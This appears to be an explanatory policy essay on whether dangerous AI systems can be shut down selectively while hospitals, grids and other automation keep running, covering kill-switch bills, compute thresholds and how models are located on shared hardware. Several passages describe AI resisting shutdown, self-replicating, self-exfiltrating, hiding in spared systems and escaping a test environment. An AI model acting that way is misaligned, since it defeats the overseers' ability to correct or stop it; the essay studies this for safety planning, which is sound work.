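# Whether dangerous AI can be shut down selectively while trusted automation keeps running

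## What does it mean to shut down AI selectively?

A selective shutdown of AI is an emergency measure that stops chosen AI systems while other automation keeps running. A developer or government that decided an advanced AI system had become dangerous would want to turn it off quickly while keeping power control, payments and medical devices running. Public debate mostly deals with the stopping, under the name "kill switch". *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley on the comparison to a factory where one big switch shuts off all the machines. Nitzberg thinks such a switch for AI is still more aspiration than reality. It would also be the wrong tool for a selective shutdown, because it would stop every system.

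### One order, three systems

Suppose a hospital has three automated systems. Patients book appointments through a scheduling agent that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small image classifier gives radiologists a first reading of each scan. The ventilators in intensive care run on control software that engineers wrote by hand and that does not learn. The government then orders everyone to shut down dangerous AI. What should happen to each of the three systems?

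The hospital is invented, but much of it has real counterparts. Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT runs on Google Cloud, reads a patient's records with the patient's permission and can set up an appointment, as HealthTech Magazine (2026) reported. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a commercial agent that handles scheduling around the clock and passes difficult calls to staff. Boston Children's and Cedars-Sinai were among the early adopters of a ChatGPT workspace for hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*. Scan readers are older and more common: *AI in radiology and interventions* counts 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices with US authorization by August 2025, more than three quarters of them in radiology. (Authorization does not show that hospitals use them.)

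A shutdown order could target the parts of the scheduling agent separately. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. The model is a program that learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, store what it learned. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and here it happens in a cloud company's data center. The software, called the agent program, is ordinary code that calls the model, holds the credentials (passwords and keys) for the appointment database, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. It may run on the hospital's own server.

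*RESCUE*, a system that screens a children's hospital's records for rare diseases, runs its agent program separately from its model. The agents run on a customized copy of Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent program, and every call to the model goes to a separate Azure endpoint. The software saves its results after each patient, so an interrupted run resumes where it stopped. Shutting down only the endpoint would leave the agent program in place, able to continue when the endpoint came back.

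The scan reader and the ventilator software are both narrow automation, meaning software or machine learning for one bounded task. The scan reader has weights and performs inference, so an order against "AI" would cover it, but the ventilator software is not AI in this sense.

An operator who wants to stop the agent and leave the other two systems running has to choose how to do it. If the cloud company stops inference on the frontier model, every customer of that model loses it. If the hospital revokes the agent's credentials, only that agent loses the ability to book anything, and the model keeps running elsewhere. Shutting down the building or the grid could also affect the other two systems, because the scan reader may run on rented chips in the same building as the frontier model and the ventilators need electricity from the same grid.

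### Misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. In one experiment the Report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A hospital's scheduling agent would have a similar fault if it had learned to keep the calendar full when the hospital wanted the sickest patients seen first. A more capable misaligned system might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown.

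Loss of control is a much stronger notion. The Report uses it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Part of the damage is the loss of other systems that people must switch off to regain control. If the only way to stop one system is to unplug a region's data centers, the hospital's scan reader stops working too. A selective shutdown aims to reduce these losses.

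Researchers disagree about how likely these scenarios are. On evidence published before December 2025, the Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a stronger warning, citing early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for the scenarios, yet supports continued monitoring because governance has to work with incomplete information and a downside much larger than the upside. Planning for selective shutdown makes sense even on the sceptical estimate, because if false alarms are likely, it is important that a mistaken shutdown does little damage.

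### Five conditions

A selective shutdown works only if all of the following hold.

1. Authorities can draw the line. The order needs a rule, whether a legal threshold or a list of models, that puts the scheduling agent on one side and the scan reader on the other.
2. Operators can find the targets. Someone has to know where the frontier model is running, under which accounts and in how many copies.
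3. Operators can cut the targets off separately, whether they make the cut at the power supply, the network or the account.
4. The spared functions work without the targets. If the scan reader gets its daily worklist from the scheduling agent, sparing it achieves little.
5. Nothing dangerous remains in the spared systems, such as a dormant copy of the model on a backup server.

The conditions trade off against each other. A broad order makes the second and fifth easier to meet, because there are fewer exceptions to recognize and check, but it makes the fourth harder, because it shuts down more of what the spared functions depend on.

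Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) start with a plain off switch in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026. They write that the argument that people can always just turn a computer off assumes people can identify dangerous activity in time, localize it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. These assumptions cover much of conditions two to four and add a time limit. They don't address how to decide what to shut down and what to keep running, presumably because a plain off switch has no exceptions to define.

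The same paper writes the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

C_int = f(L_loc, O_obs, A_auth, I_iso, D_dep, B_red)

In order, these are the ability to localize the process, the observability of its behavior, the authority to act, the ability to isolate components, the dependence of important functions on the system, and the availability of an independent fallback (a simpler or older way of doing the job). Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the function f, so the formula is only a checklist and can't be used to compute a score. It does include a requirement that is only assumed in the five conditions, that somebody has the authority to give the order and enforce it.

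Their distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to is more useful for the hospital. Suppose the cloud company stops the frontier model at nine in the morning. By then the agent has moved forty appointments, sent messages to the patients and handed a list of cancellations to a billing program, which is still working through it. The process continues even though the component is off, and it may even grow if a second copy of the agent runs with another provider. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, makes a related point to Hall. He would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. An operator's target list therefore has to include agent programs, credentials and queued jobs as well as models.

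### Stopping too much and stopping too little

No line between dangerous and harmless AI systems will be right in every case, so a selective shutdown will make mistakes. It can stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

If the order wrongly shuts down the scan-reading software, radiologists have to read every scan unaided and the queue lengthens. The harm starts immediately, is visible to everyone, and grows by the hour. Most of it ends when the hospital turns the software back on, but a patient diagnosed too late can't recover the lost time.

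Missing a dangerous system is cheap to correct if the system stays where it is. Operators notice it the next day and stop it then. If the system can copy itself, the error compounds. Suppose a shutdown stops a fraction c of the running copies and the survivors double in number every T days. They are back at their original number after

T × log₂(1 / (1 − c)) days.

If 99% of the copies are stopped, the rest must double about 6.6 times to restore the original number, and stopping 99.9% raises that to just under 10. Cutting the number of survivors by a factor of ten therefore adds only 3.3 doublings, and the only lasting fix is to reach the last copy or take away what the copies need to spread. This calculation is crude, since real copies need chips, accounts and money, and alert defenders would slow them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, again on evidence from before December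 2025, that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. People can also copy models, and once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

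Whether to stop a doubtful system depends on the probability p that it is dangerous, the extra loss L from leaving it running if it is, and the loss S from stopping it. Stopping is better when p is greater than S/L. A system's ability to copy itself raises L, so less suspicion is needed to justify stopping it. For the scheduling agent, S is small because receptionists can answer telephones, so even a modest suspicion is enough. For the ventilators, S is measured in lives and p is close to zero, so they should keep running.

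Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a highly capable system has just escaped its operators but still depends on chips and networks that defenders can identify. A selective shutdown is most likely to work during this window, but this is also when there is the least evidence. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND, warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Michael Vermeer, another RAND researcher, adds that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they lose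 money and competitive position in a shutdown. Companies left to decide for themselves are therefore more likely to shut down too little than too much.

### From one facility to the power grid

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by the severity of the incident that calls for them. The classes also order the measures by selectivity.

| Class | What authorities restrict | Effect on the example hospital |
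|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system, or at most one facility | The scheduling agent stops and the rest runs |
| 1 | Computing clusters, cloud regions, networks, autonomous robots | The scan reader also stops if it needs the affected region or network |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure at large, including power and production | Everything stops when backup power runs out |

Only Class 0 is fully selective. Class 1 can be limited to a region or network, but it disables everything there. Class 2 is not selective. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for when human disempowerment is imminent. He calls for extremely high-confidence verification before anyone uses it, but concedes that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

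The steps between the classes are probably uneven. Gruetzemacher argues that an incident too big for one data center will usually involve many cooperating agents or a system spread over many sites, so closing two or three data centers is unlikely to be enough. He says that his scheme does not assume identifiable AI systems with identifiable infrastructure, and that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, "if not likely". Similarly, Vermeer told Hall that he considers a local cutoff "technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible, and that he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

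### With and without an opponent

How selectively AI can be shut down also depends on the kind of failure. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In the accidental kind, people lose control because of how systems fit together. Agents may interact faster than people can supervise them, or compete for a shared resource until they exhaust it. A society may also rely on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it. In the adversarial kind, an AI system works to undermine human control.

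For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down in a similar way when a safety reading leaves its permitted range. For adversarial cases he recommends escalation, in which officials authorize each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

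Only the adversarial case involves an AI that tries to evade the shutdown. Suppose the scheduling agents of twenty hospitals start outbidding one another for the same ambulance slots. Cutting the link between them ends the episode, and the agents have no reason to hide on the scan reader's server. A capable misaligned system would respond to the same cut by looking for another route, and it could hide in any of the functions that were spared. The second and fifth conditions, finding the targets and checking the spared systems, then become far harder to meet.

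In the first hours, responders may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher describes deeply embedded systems whose combined behavior looks adversarial even though no strategy is behind it. Responders who wrongly assume an accident will reset too early and let the system start again. If they wrongly assume an adversary, they will keep the system disconnected longer than necessary while the spared functions run on their fallbacks. Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect whatever it protects if the breaker itself fails or is compromised. That default is right for the scheduling agent, but it could kill patients if the ventilators were wired to the same breaker.

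## Which systems would be stopped and which spared?

Staff at the hospital with the scheduling agent, the scan reader and the ventilators would not know which systems to turn off if they were ordered to "shut down dangerous AI". They need a rule they can apply in minutes. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested rules based on a model's training cost, its revenue, its capability and independence, what it can act on, and what it is called.

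A threshold can serve two purposes. In most of the bills, it determines which companies must keep a working off switch, and officials choose what to shut down after something has gone wrong. But if a training method that every developer uses turned out to produce misaligned systems, officials would have no time to examine each one. The threshold itself would then determine which systems were stopped and which were spared, so it would have to separate them correctly without anyone having examined them.

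### Training cost and compute

Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can count them, more of them usually buys more capability, and the total exists before the model has done any harm. This makes it attractive as a legal test, but the proposed thresholds are far apart:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price.
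- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10²⁵ operations and lets the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the number every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

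A rough conversion makes these comparable. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, then

cost = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2.50.

On these assumed figures, 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.7 million, 10²⁵ cost $17 million, and $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is therefore nearly sixty times as high as MIRI's. Some existing models fall between the two thresholds, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

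Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each question of one puzzle test. At that rate, a thousand questions take as much computing as a training run at MIRI's threshold. A modest model that runs for a long time on many chips may therefore be more capable than its training compute suggests.

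### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act imposes duties on a company that operates a covered system, or a product that incorporates one, if the company offers the system to outsiders through a programming interface or hosted service and took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

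Revenue is a reasonable proxy for how many people depend on a system, and the test keeps small firms out, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model that a developer uses only internally earns no revenue. A new model has no previous year, so if the test applies to each model separately, it misses the newest ones when their behavior is least familiar. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to revise both definitions every year and to consider capabilities and how developers release weights.

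A break-in in July 2026 shows why the repair might be needed. An agent built on OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to this incident. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal evaluation with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It is unclear whether the Act would have applied.

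Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

1. slowing inference, limiting access or reducing the chips available to the system
2. disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
3. suspending it
4. shutting it down
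5. moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The fifth measure matters most to the hospital, since its scheduling agent could use last year's model to keep booking appointments. This helps only if the older model is sound. It may be free of the fault if the fault came from the latest round of training, but two versions that share most of their training may also share the fault.

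The bill also requires the department to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This duty applies when the department writes its rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat it. An order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That wording covers two of the three quantities in the first section's stopping rule, the probability of danger and the loss from leaving the system running, but omits the harm from stopping it.

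The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get neither a shutdown button nor access to the company's servers. The company must preserve the weights, tell operators and users as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department then has five days to reply. The order stays in force during that time, and if the department doesn't reply, the request fails. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before anyone has to reconsider it, even if a hospital depends on the system and has no fallback.

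Under the bill, an order could follow ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended conduct, or sabotage of a shutdown instruction. It could also follow a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition is much looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it applies even if control is easy to regain. The coin-collecting agent from the first section would qualify if it were expensive enough and in public use. Officials would have wide discretion over which covered system to stop.

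California's legislature had already dealt with some of these problems in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and every derivative under their control, including fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. When shutting down, they would have had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. In this respect SB 1047 was stricter than the Kill Switch Act, because the duty applied at the moment of the shutdown. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He added that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

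### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the proposed shutdown powers was law at the start of December 2026. Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted a vote before the outgoing Congress ended on January 3, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The House and Senate versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were also in committee. On November 19, three other representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that this standard leaves the decision to judgment under pressure, since the outline does not specify what evidence would meet it.

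Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may still move faster. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

California is the most likely state to act first. Newsom convened four experts by executive order in September and released the resulting recommendations on November 18. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would let the state order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain its own system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and they would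 have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure favors selective shutdown more than anything in the federal bill does. If suspending one hospital's account were enough, officials could not stop the model for everyone.

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

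### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Cost and revenue are proxies, and a direct test would be based on what makes a system hard to control. Aguirre proposes three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees the greatest danger in systems that rank high on all three. An autonomous system can act without waiting for a person, a general one can find methods its developers never considered, and an intelligent one is likely to succeed.

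*Keep the Future Human*, in its chapter "Engineering the future", groups AI systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and high capability. It considers systems with only one the least problematic. Examples are an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which is highly capable at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and the book says they need serious management. It argues that systems with all three at or above the level of top human experts should not exist until people know how to control them.

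This criterion handles narrow automation well. A ventilator controller acts alone thousands of times a day, but it has no generality, so it would be spared no matter how many hospitals used it. It is harder to measure which systems are too autonomous, because Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra and gives no score above which autonomy counts as high. Autonomy also depends on the agent program as much as on the model. A programmer can connect a model that only answers questions to a loop that gives it tools and lets it run overnight, which changes the system's class without changing the weights. Aguirre would enforce his line partly with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which brings back the problems of compute thresholds.

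### Tools and names

A tool-based rule would stop systems that can act, for example by running code, sending messages, moving money or controlling machines. OpenAI applied a similar rule in September 2026, when it paused tool use by its most capable models. None of the bills uses tool access as its threshold, but the Kill Switch Act would allow orders that restrict a capability, so an order could remove a model's tools. A critic named Marlin argued in Computer Weekly that a switch has to reach "what the agent can do and touch" as well as the model.

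The advantage of this rule is that it can restrict a system without shutting it down completely. The hospital's scheduling agent could lose its database credentials and still tell patients when the clinic opens. But the rule misses systems that have no tools and can persuade a person to act for them. It is also too broad if read literally, because simple control equipment acts on the world all day.

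A list of named models is the most precise rule and the quickest to apply, because a provider can tell within minutes whether it runs one of them. The Commerce Department took this approach when, as Lieu's office describes, it turned to export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the list must be kept up to date, and it misses successors, fine-tuned copies under other names, and dangerous models that nobody has identified. It suits an incident traced to a known model, but would be of little use if the problem affected a whole generation of models.

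### Six systems

The differences between the rules are clearest in particular cases. A protection relay watches a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current goes outside set limits. A scan classifier marks suspicious X-rays for a radiologist. A fraud scorer rates card payments. A support bot answers a shop's customers by calling a frontier model, and a coding agent uses the same model to write and run software. A warehouse robot runs on a smaller general model that cost $20 million to train, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations using the conversion above. In this example, the official list includes only the frontier model.

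| System | Training over $100 million | Training over 10²⁵ FLOP | High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Can act through tools | Named on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Spared | Spared | Spared (autonomous only) | Stopped, if opening a breaker counts | Spared |
| Scan classifier | Spared | Spared | Spared (capable only) | Spared | Spared |
| Fraud scorer | Spared | Spared | Spared (narrow) | Stopped if it blocks payments itself | Spared |
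| Support bot | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear (little autonomy) | Stopped if it can issue refunds | Stopped |
| Coding agent | Stopped | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Warehouse robot | Spared | Stopped | Unclear (intelligence unknown) | Stopped | Spared |

All the rules spare the scan classifier, and all of them stop the coding agent if Aguirre's test gives the likely answer. The worst mistake in the table is that the tool rule stops the relay. A relay is very unlikely to be a misaligned system, and switching off relays across a grid would leave lines unprotected or force operators to disconnect them. An order against "automated systems with control over equipment" could do this unintentionally. If the tool rule applied only to systems that contain a general model, it would spare the relay and the fraud scorer and still stop the other three systems it covers.

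The robot is a harder case. The $100 million threshold and a named list would both spare it, while the 10²⁵ threshold would stop it, but neither threshold measures what a robot can do in a warehouse. Sparing it would be correct if the emergency concerned one frontier model. If the emergency concerned general models as a class, exempting a robot that can move and handle objects would be an obvious omission.

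The revenue test affects who receives the order more than which systems stop. The shop with the support bot does not sell access to the model or earn $500 million from it, so it has no duties. The order would go to the model's provider, and the shop would learn about it from a notice or its customers.

### A moratorium would spare all six

MIRI's thresholds do not work as a shutdown rule because the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted restricts new training and research while leaving today's models in use. All six systems in the table would therefore keep running. Inspectors would monitor any concentration of chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also explicitly exempts application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. A hospital could train a new scan classifier without approval if the training used fewer than 10²² operations.

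The scheme depends on starting early. Scher and colleagues write that if a trained system could already cause a catastrophe by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. A selective shutdown starts from that situation. The threshold of 10²⁴ is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. That caution does little harm when it only blocks a future training run, but an emergency order that used the same threshold to decide what to switch off would take down many ordinary services that run on older or smaller models.

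In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, favor exempting medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They add that the exemptions would depend on how well governments can verify that nobody is using the chips to develop more capable AI. Under this approach, if inspectors can't distinguish a hospital's scan classifier from a forbidden training run on the same chips, they have to stop both or accept the risk, so even a harmless system can lose its exemption.

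### Narrow products built on general models

An exemption for medical AI needs the condition about generality because a product's purpose does not reliably show what kind of model it uses. *RESCUE*, the rare-disease screening system from the first section, does one medical job using OpenAI's agent program and a cloud-hosted model. Many products sold as narrow tools also put a general model behind an interface for one task. For example, the model behind a store's support bot can answer questions about a parcel, but it can also write software.

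The main objection to any selective shutdown that spares "narrow AI" is that a narrow product may run on a frontier model. The developer's instructions limit what the product usually does, but the model keeps its other abilities, and users often get round such instructions. Scher and colleagues note that it is still relatively easy to craft inputs that make frontier models produce what their developers try to prevent. If the frontier model were misaligned, sparing every product labelled narrow would leave it running in thousands of shops and clinics.

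One option is to draw the line at the underlying model, so that a support bot counts as frontier AI if it calls a frontier model, however the product is labeled. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly works this way. It covers operators of systems that "incorporate" the technology, and in practice an order to the provider affects every product using the model at once. The provider can also suspend a single account or pattern of use, so it could stop a coding agent and leave the support bot connected. The text of SB 1047 went further by counting copies of a model combined with other software as derivatives.

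I think the reply succeeds for models that a provider hosts. Shutting down a whole model makes it clear what has to stop, but every narrow product that runs on the model then stops or needs a replacement, including products that some hospital or utility relies on.

It works less well in three situations. First, a product may switch between several models depending on price, so neither the shop nor its customers know which one is in use. Second, the shop may run downloaded weights on its own server, where there is no provider to receive an order. Marlin says that no US order can reach open or foreign copies either. Third, a system may combine several components that each fall below the threshold, and a threshold applied to each model separately would miss the capability of the whole. Keep the Future Human recommends such composite systems, in which no part comes close to human-level general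 intelligence but the whole is highly general and capable, because people can monitor how the parts work together.

A combined rule would avoid some of these mistakes. Officials could identify suspect systems by their underlying model, then decide how much of each to stop based on its tool access. The coding agent would stop completely. The support bot would no longer be able to issue refunds, but might keep answering questions if officials judged plain text safe enough. Officials would still need to examine composite systems as a whole. The relay, the scan classifier and the fraud scorer would keep running by default, provided their operators can show that no general model is involved.

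### Why fixed thresholds age

All of the numerical lines also move over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations now, it will take a smaller number C₁ after

log(C₀ / C₁) ÷ log 3 years.

In about 3.7 years, a model at 10²⁴ operations would therefore match one at the Kill Switch Act's threshold, which is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the earlier conversion. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall far below the threshold.

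A dollar threshold can also stop covering a model when computing prices fall. The Kill Switch Act applies the "prevailing" price of cloud computing without specifying a date. If that means the price on the day of the order, a model that cost $150 million to train would count as a $75 million model once prices halve, and the Act would no longer cover it even though it is no safer. SB 1047 avoided this by using prices at the start of training. The secretary of homeland security could set the date by rule, since the Act leaves the cost calculation to that office.

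Rules based on training compute or copied weights could also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities with far less compute. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens, or pieces of text). A student with 8 billion weights that first learned from 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Training it on another 10 billion tokens of the teacher's output adds less than a thousandth to that total. The student stays below even MIRI's strict threshold, and because it contains no copied weights, a rule about copies and derivatives would probably miss it too. It will usually be weaker than its teacher, which limits the damage, but it may have the ability that raised concern about the teacher.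 Lawmakers could count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but developers would then need to record whose outputs they trained on.

Both federal bills provide for annual revision of the threshold, which deals with the steady part of the trend. To keep pace, the threshold has to fall to a third of its value every year, and each cut makes it cover more harmless systems. Scher and colleagues warn that common consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size just after an annual revision would leave the threshold about seven times too high until the next revision.

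## Can a dangerous system be told apart from others on shared hardware?

Once officials decide which systems must stop, someone has to find the machines running them. Frontier models run in data centers that many customers share, and one copy of a model can serve thousands of products at once. How well anyone can pick out a single system depends on how companies serve their models and what each company can observe.

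### How a large model is served

Suppose a developer offers its frontier model to a shop's support bot and to a coding agent. Serving both takes five steps:

1. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, finds enough free chips in a cloud company's data center. Other customers (tenants) use the neighboring machines, and small jobs sometimes share a chip.
2. The serving software copies the weights from storage into the chips' memory. The security company ARMO describes this as a normal part of every start under Kubernetes, a common scheduler. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of it.
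3. The customers' agent programs send their prompts, the text the model has to work on. Each prompt comes with a credential that identifies an account.
4. The chips read the whole prompt in a short, intense burst (prefill) and then write the answer one token at a time (decode).
5. The server runs many customers' requests together in a batch, and adds and removes requests at every step.

Because of the batching, a question about a parcel and the coding agent's next command can pass through the same weights at the same moment. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "instance" for one user's running agent, with its own history and tools, and note that calls from different instances may share a batch on the same hardware. An inspector examining the chips would find one model and no separate support bot. The two products differ in their accounts, their instructions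 and the tools their agent programs can access.

Hardware measurements might tell two models apart, because different models occupy different memory. When two customers use the same model, the only useful evidence for telling them apart is in the developer's logs.

### Who can see what

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving the model | Prompts, answers, times, accounts | What the agent program does with an answer |
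| Cloud provider | Bills, number of chips, memory, power, network traffic | Prompts and the content of the computation |
| Business using the agent | The agent program, its credentials and its actions | Which machines run the model |
| Outsider affected by the agent | The agent's actions | The model, the developer and the account |
| Government | What companies report | Most of the above |

The developer has the best view of what its model is asked to do. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that the developer logs the input, output, time, session and account of every call. They point out that the log covers only what passes through the developer's interface. If the coding agent deletes a database, the developer may have a record of the model writing the command, but not of the deletion.

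Cloud providers know more about their machines than about the content customers process on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that non-confidential records, most of which providers already hold, can show what type of work a customer runs and how much computing it has used. It proposes using those records to make providers intermediaries for regulators. Some customers, however, pay to limit what providers can see. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measures the cost of running language models inside enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that keep out other tenants and the provider's administrators. Customers want this protection because inference needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, as a paper from Anthropic explains, and the owners of all three want to keep them secret.

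Customers could not supply the missing information. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* notes that buyers of inference cannot verify what hardware serves them, and cites reports that some providers substitute slightly different models.

To find every copy of one model, a government has to combine the developer's records of which cloud accounts it rents with the cloud provider's records of which machines those accounts use. This works well when the developer hosts the model and cooperates. If another company has downloaded the weights and runs them on rented chips, the developer has no record of which machines run the model, and the government has to search using billing records, memory use, power use and network traffic.

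### What memory use reveals

A model's weights have to be in memory while it runs at full speed, so memory use gives a rough idea of its size. If a model has N weights of b bytes each and a chip holds M bytes, it needs at least

N × b ÷ M chips, rounded up.

The table applies this to chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The 8-billion-weight student is the distilled model from the previous section.

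| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | 1.05 trillion | 0.5 | 525 GB | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 120 billion | 0.5 | about 60 GB | 1 |
| Distilled student | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Scan classifier | 25 million | 2 | 0.05 GB | 1, with room for 1,600 copies |

These are minimum figures, since the server also needs memory for the text it is processing. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, because each has more memory. The largest chip tested in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) holds 192 GB, and six of those could hold Mistral Large 4 at one byte per weight.

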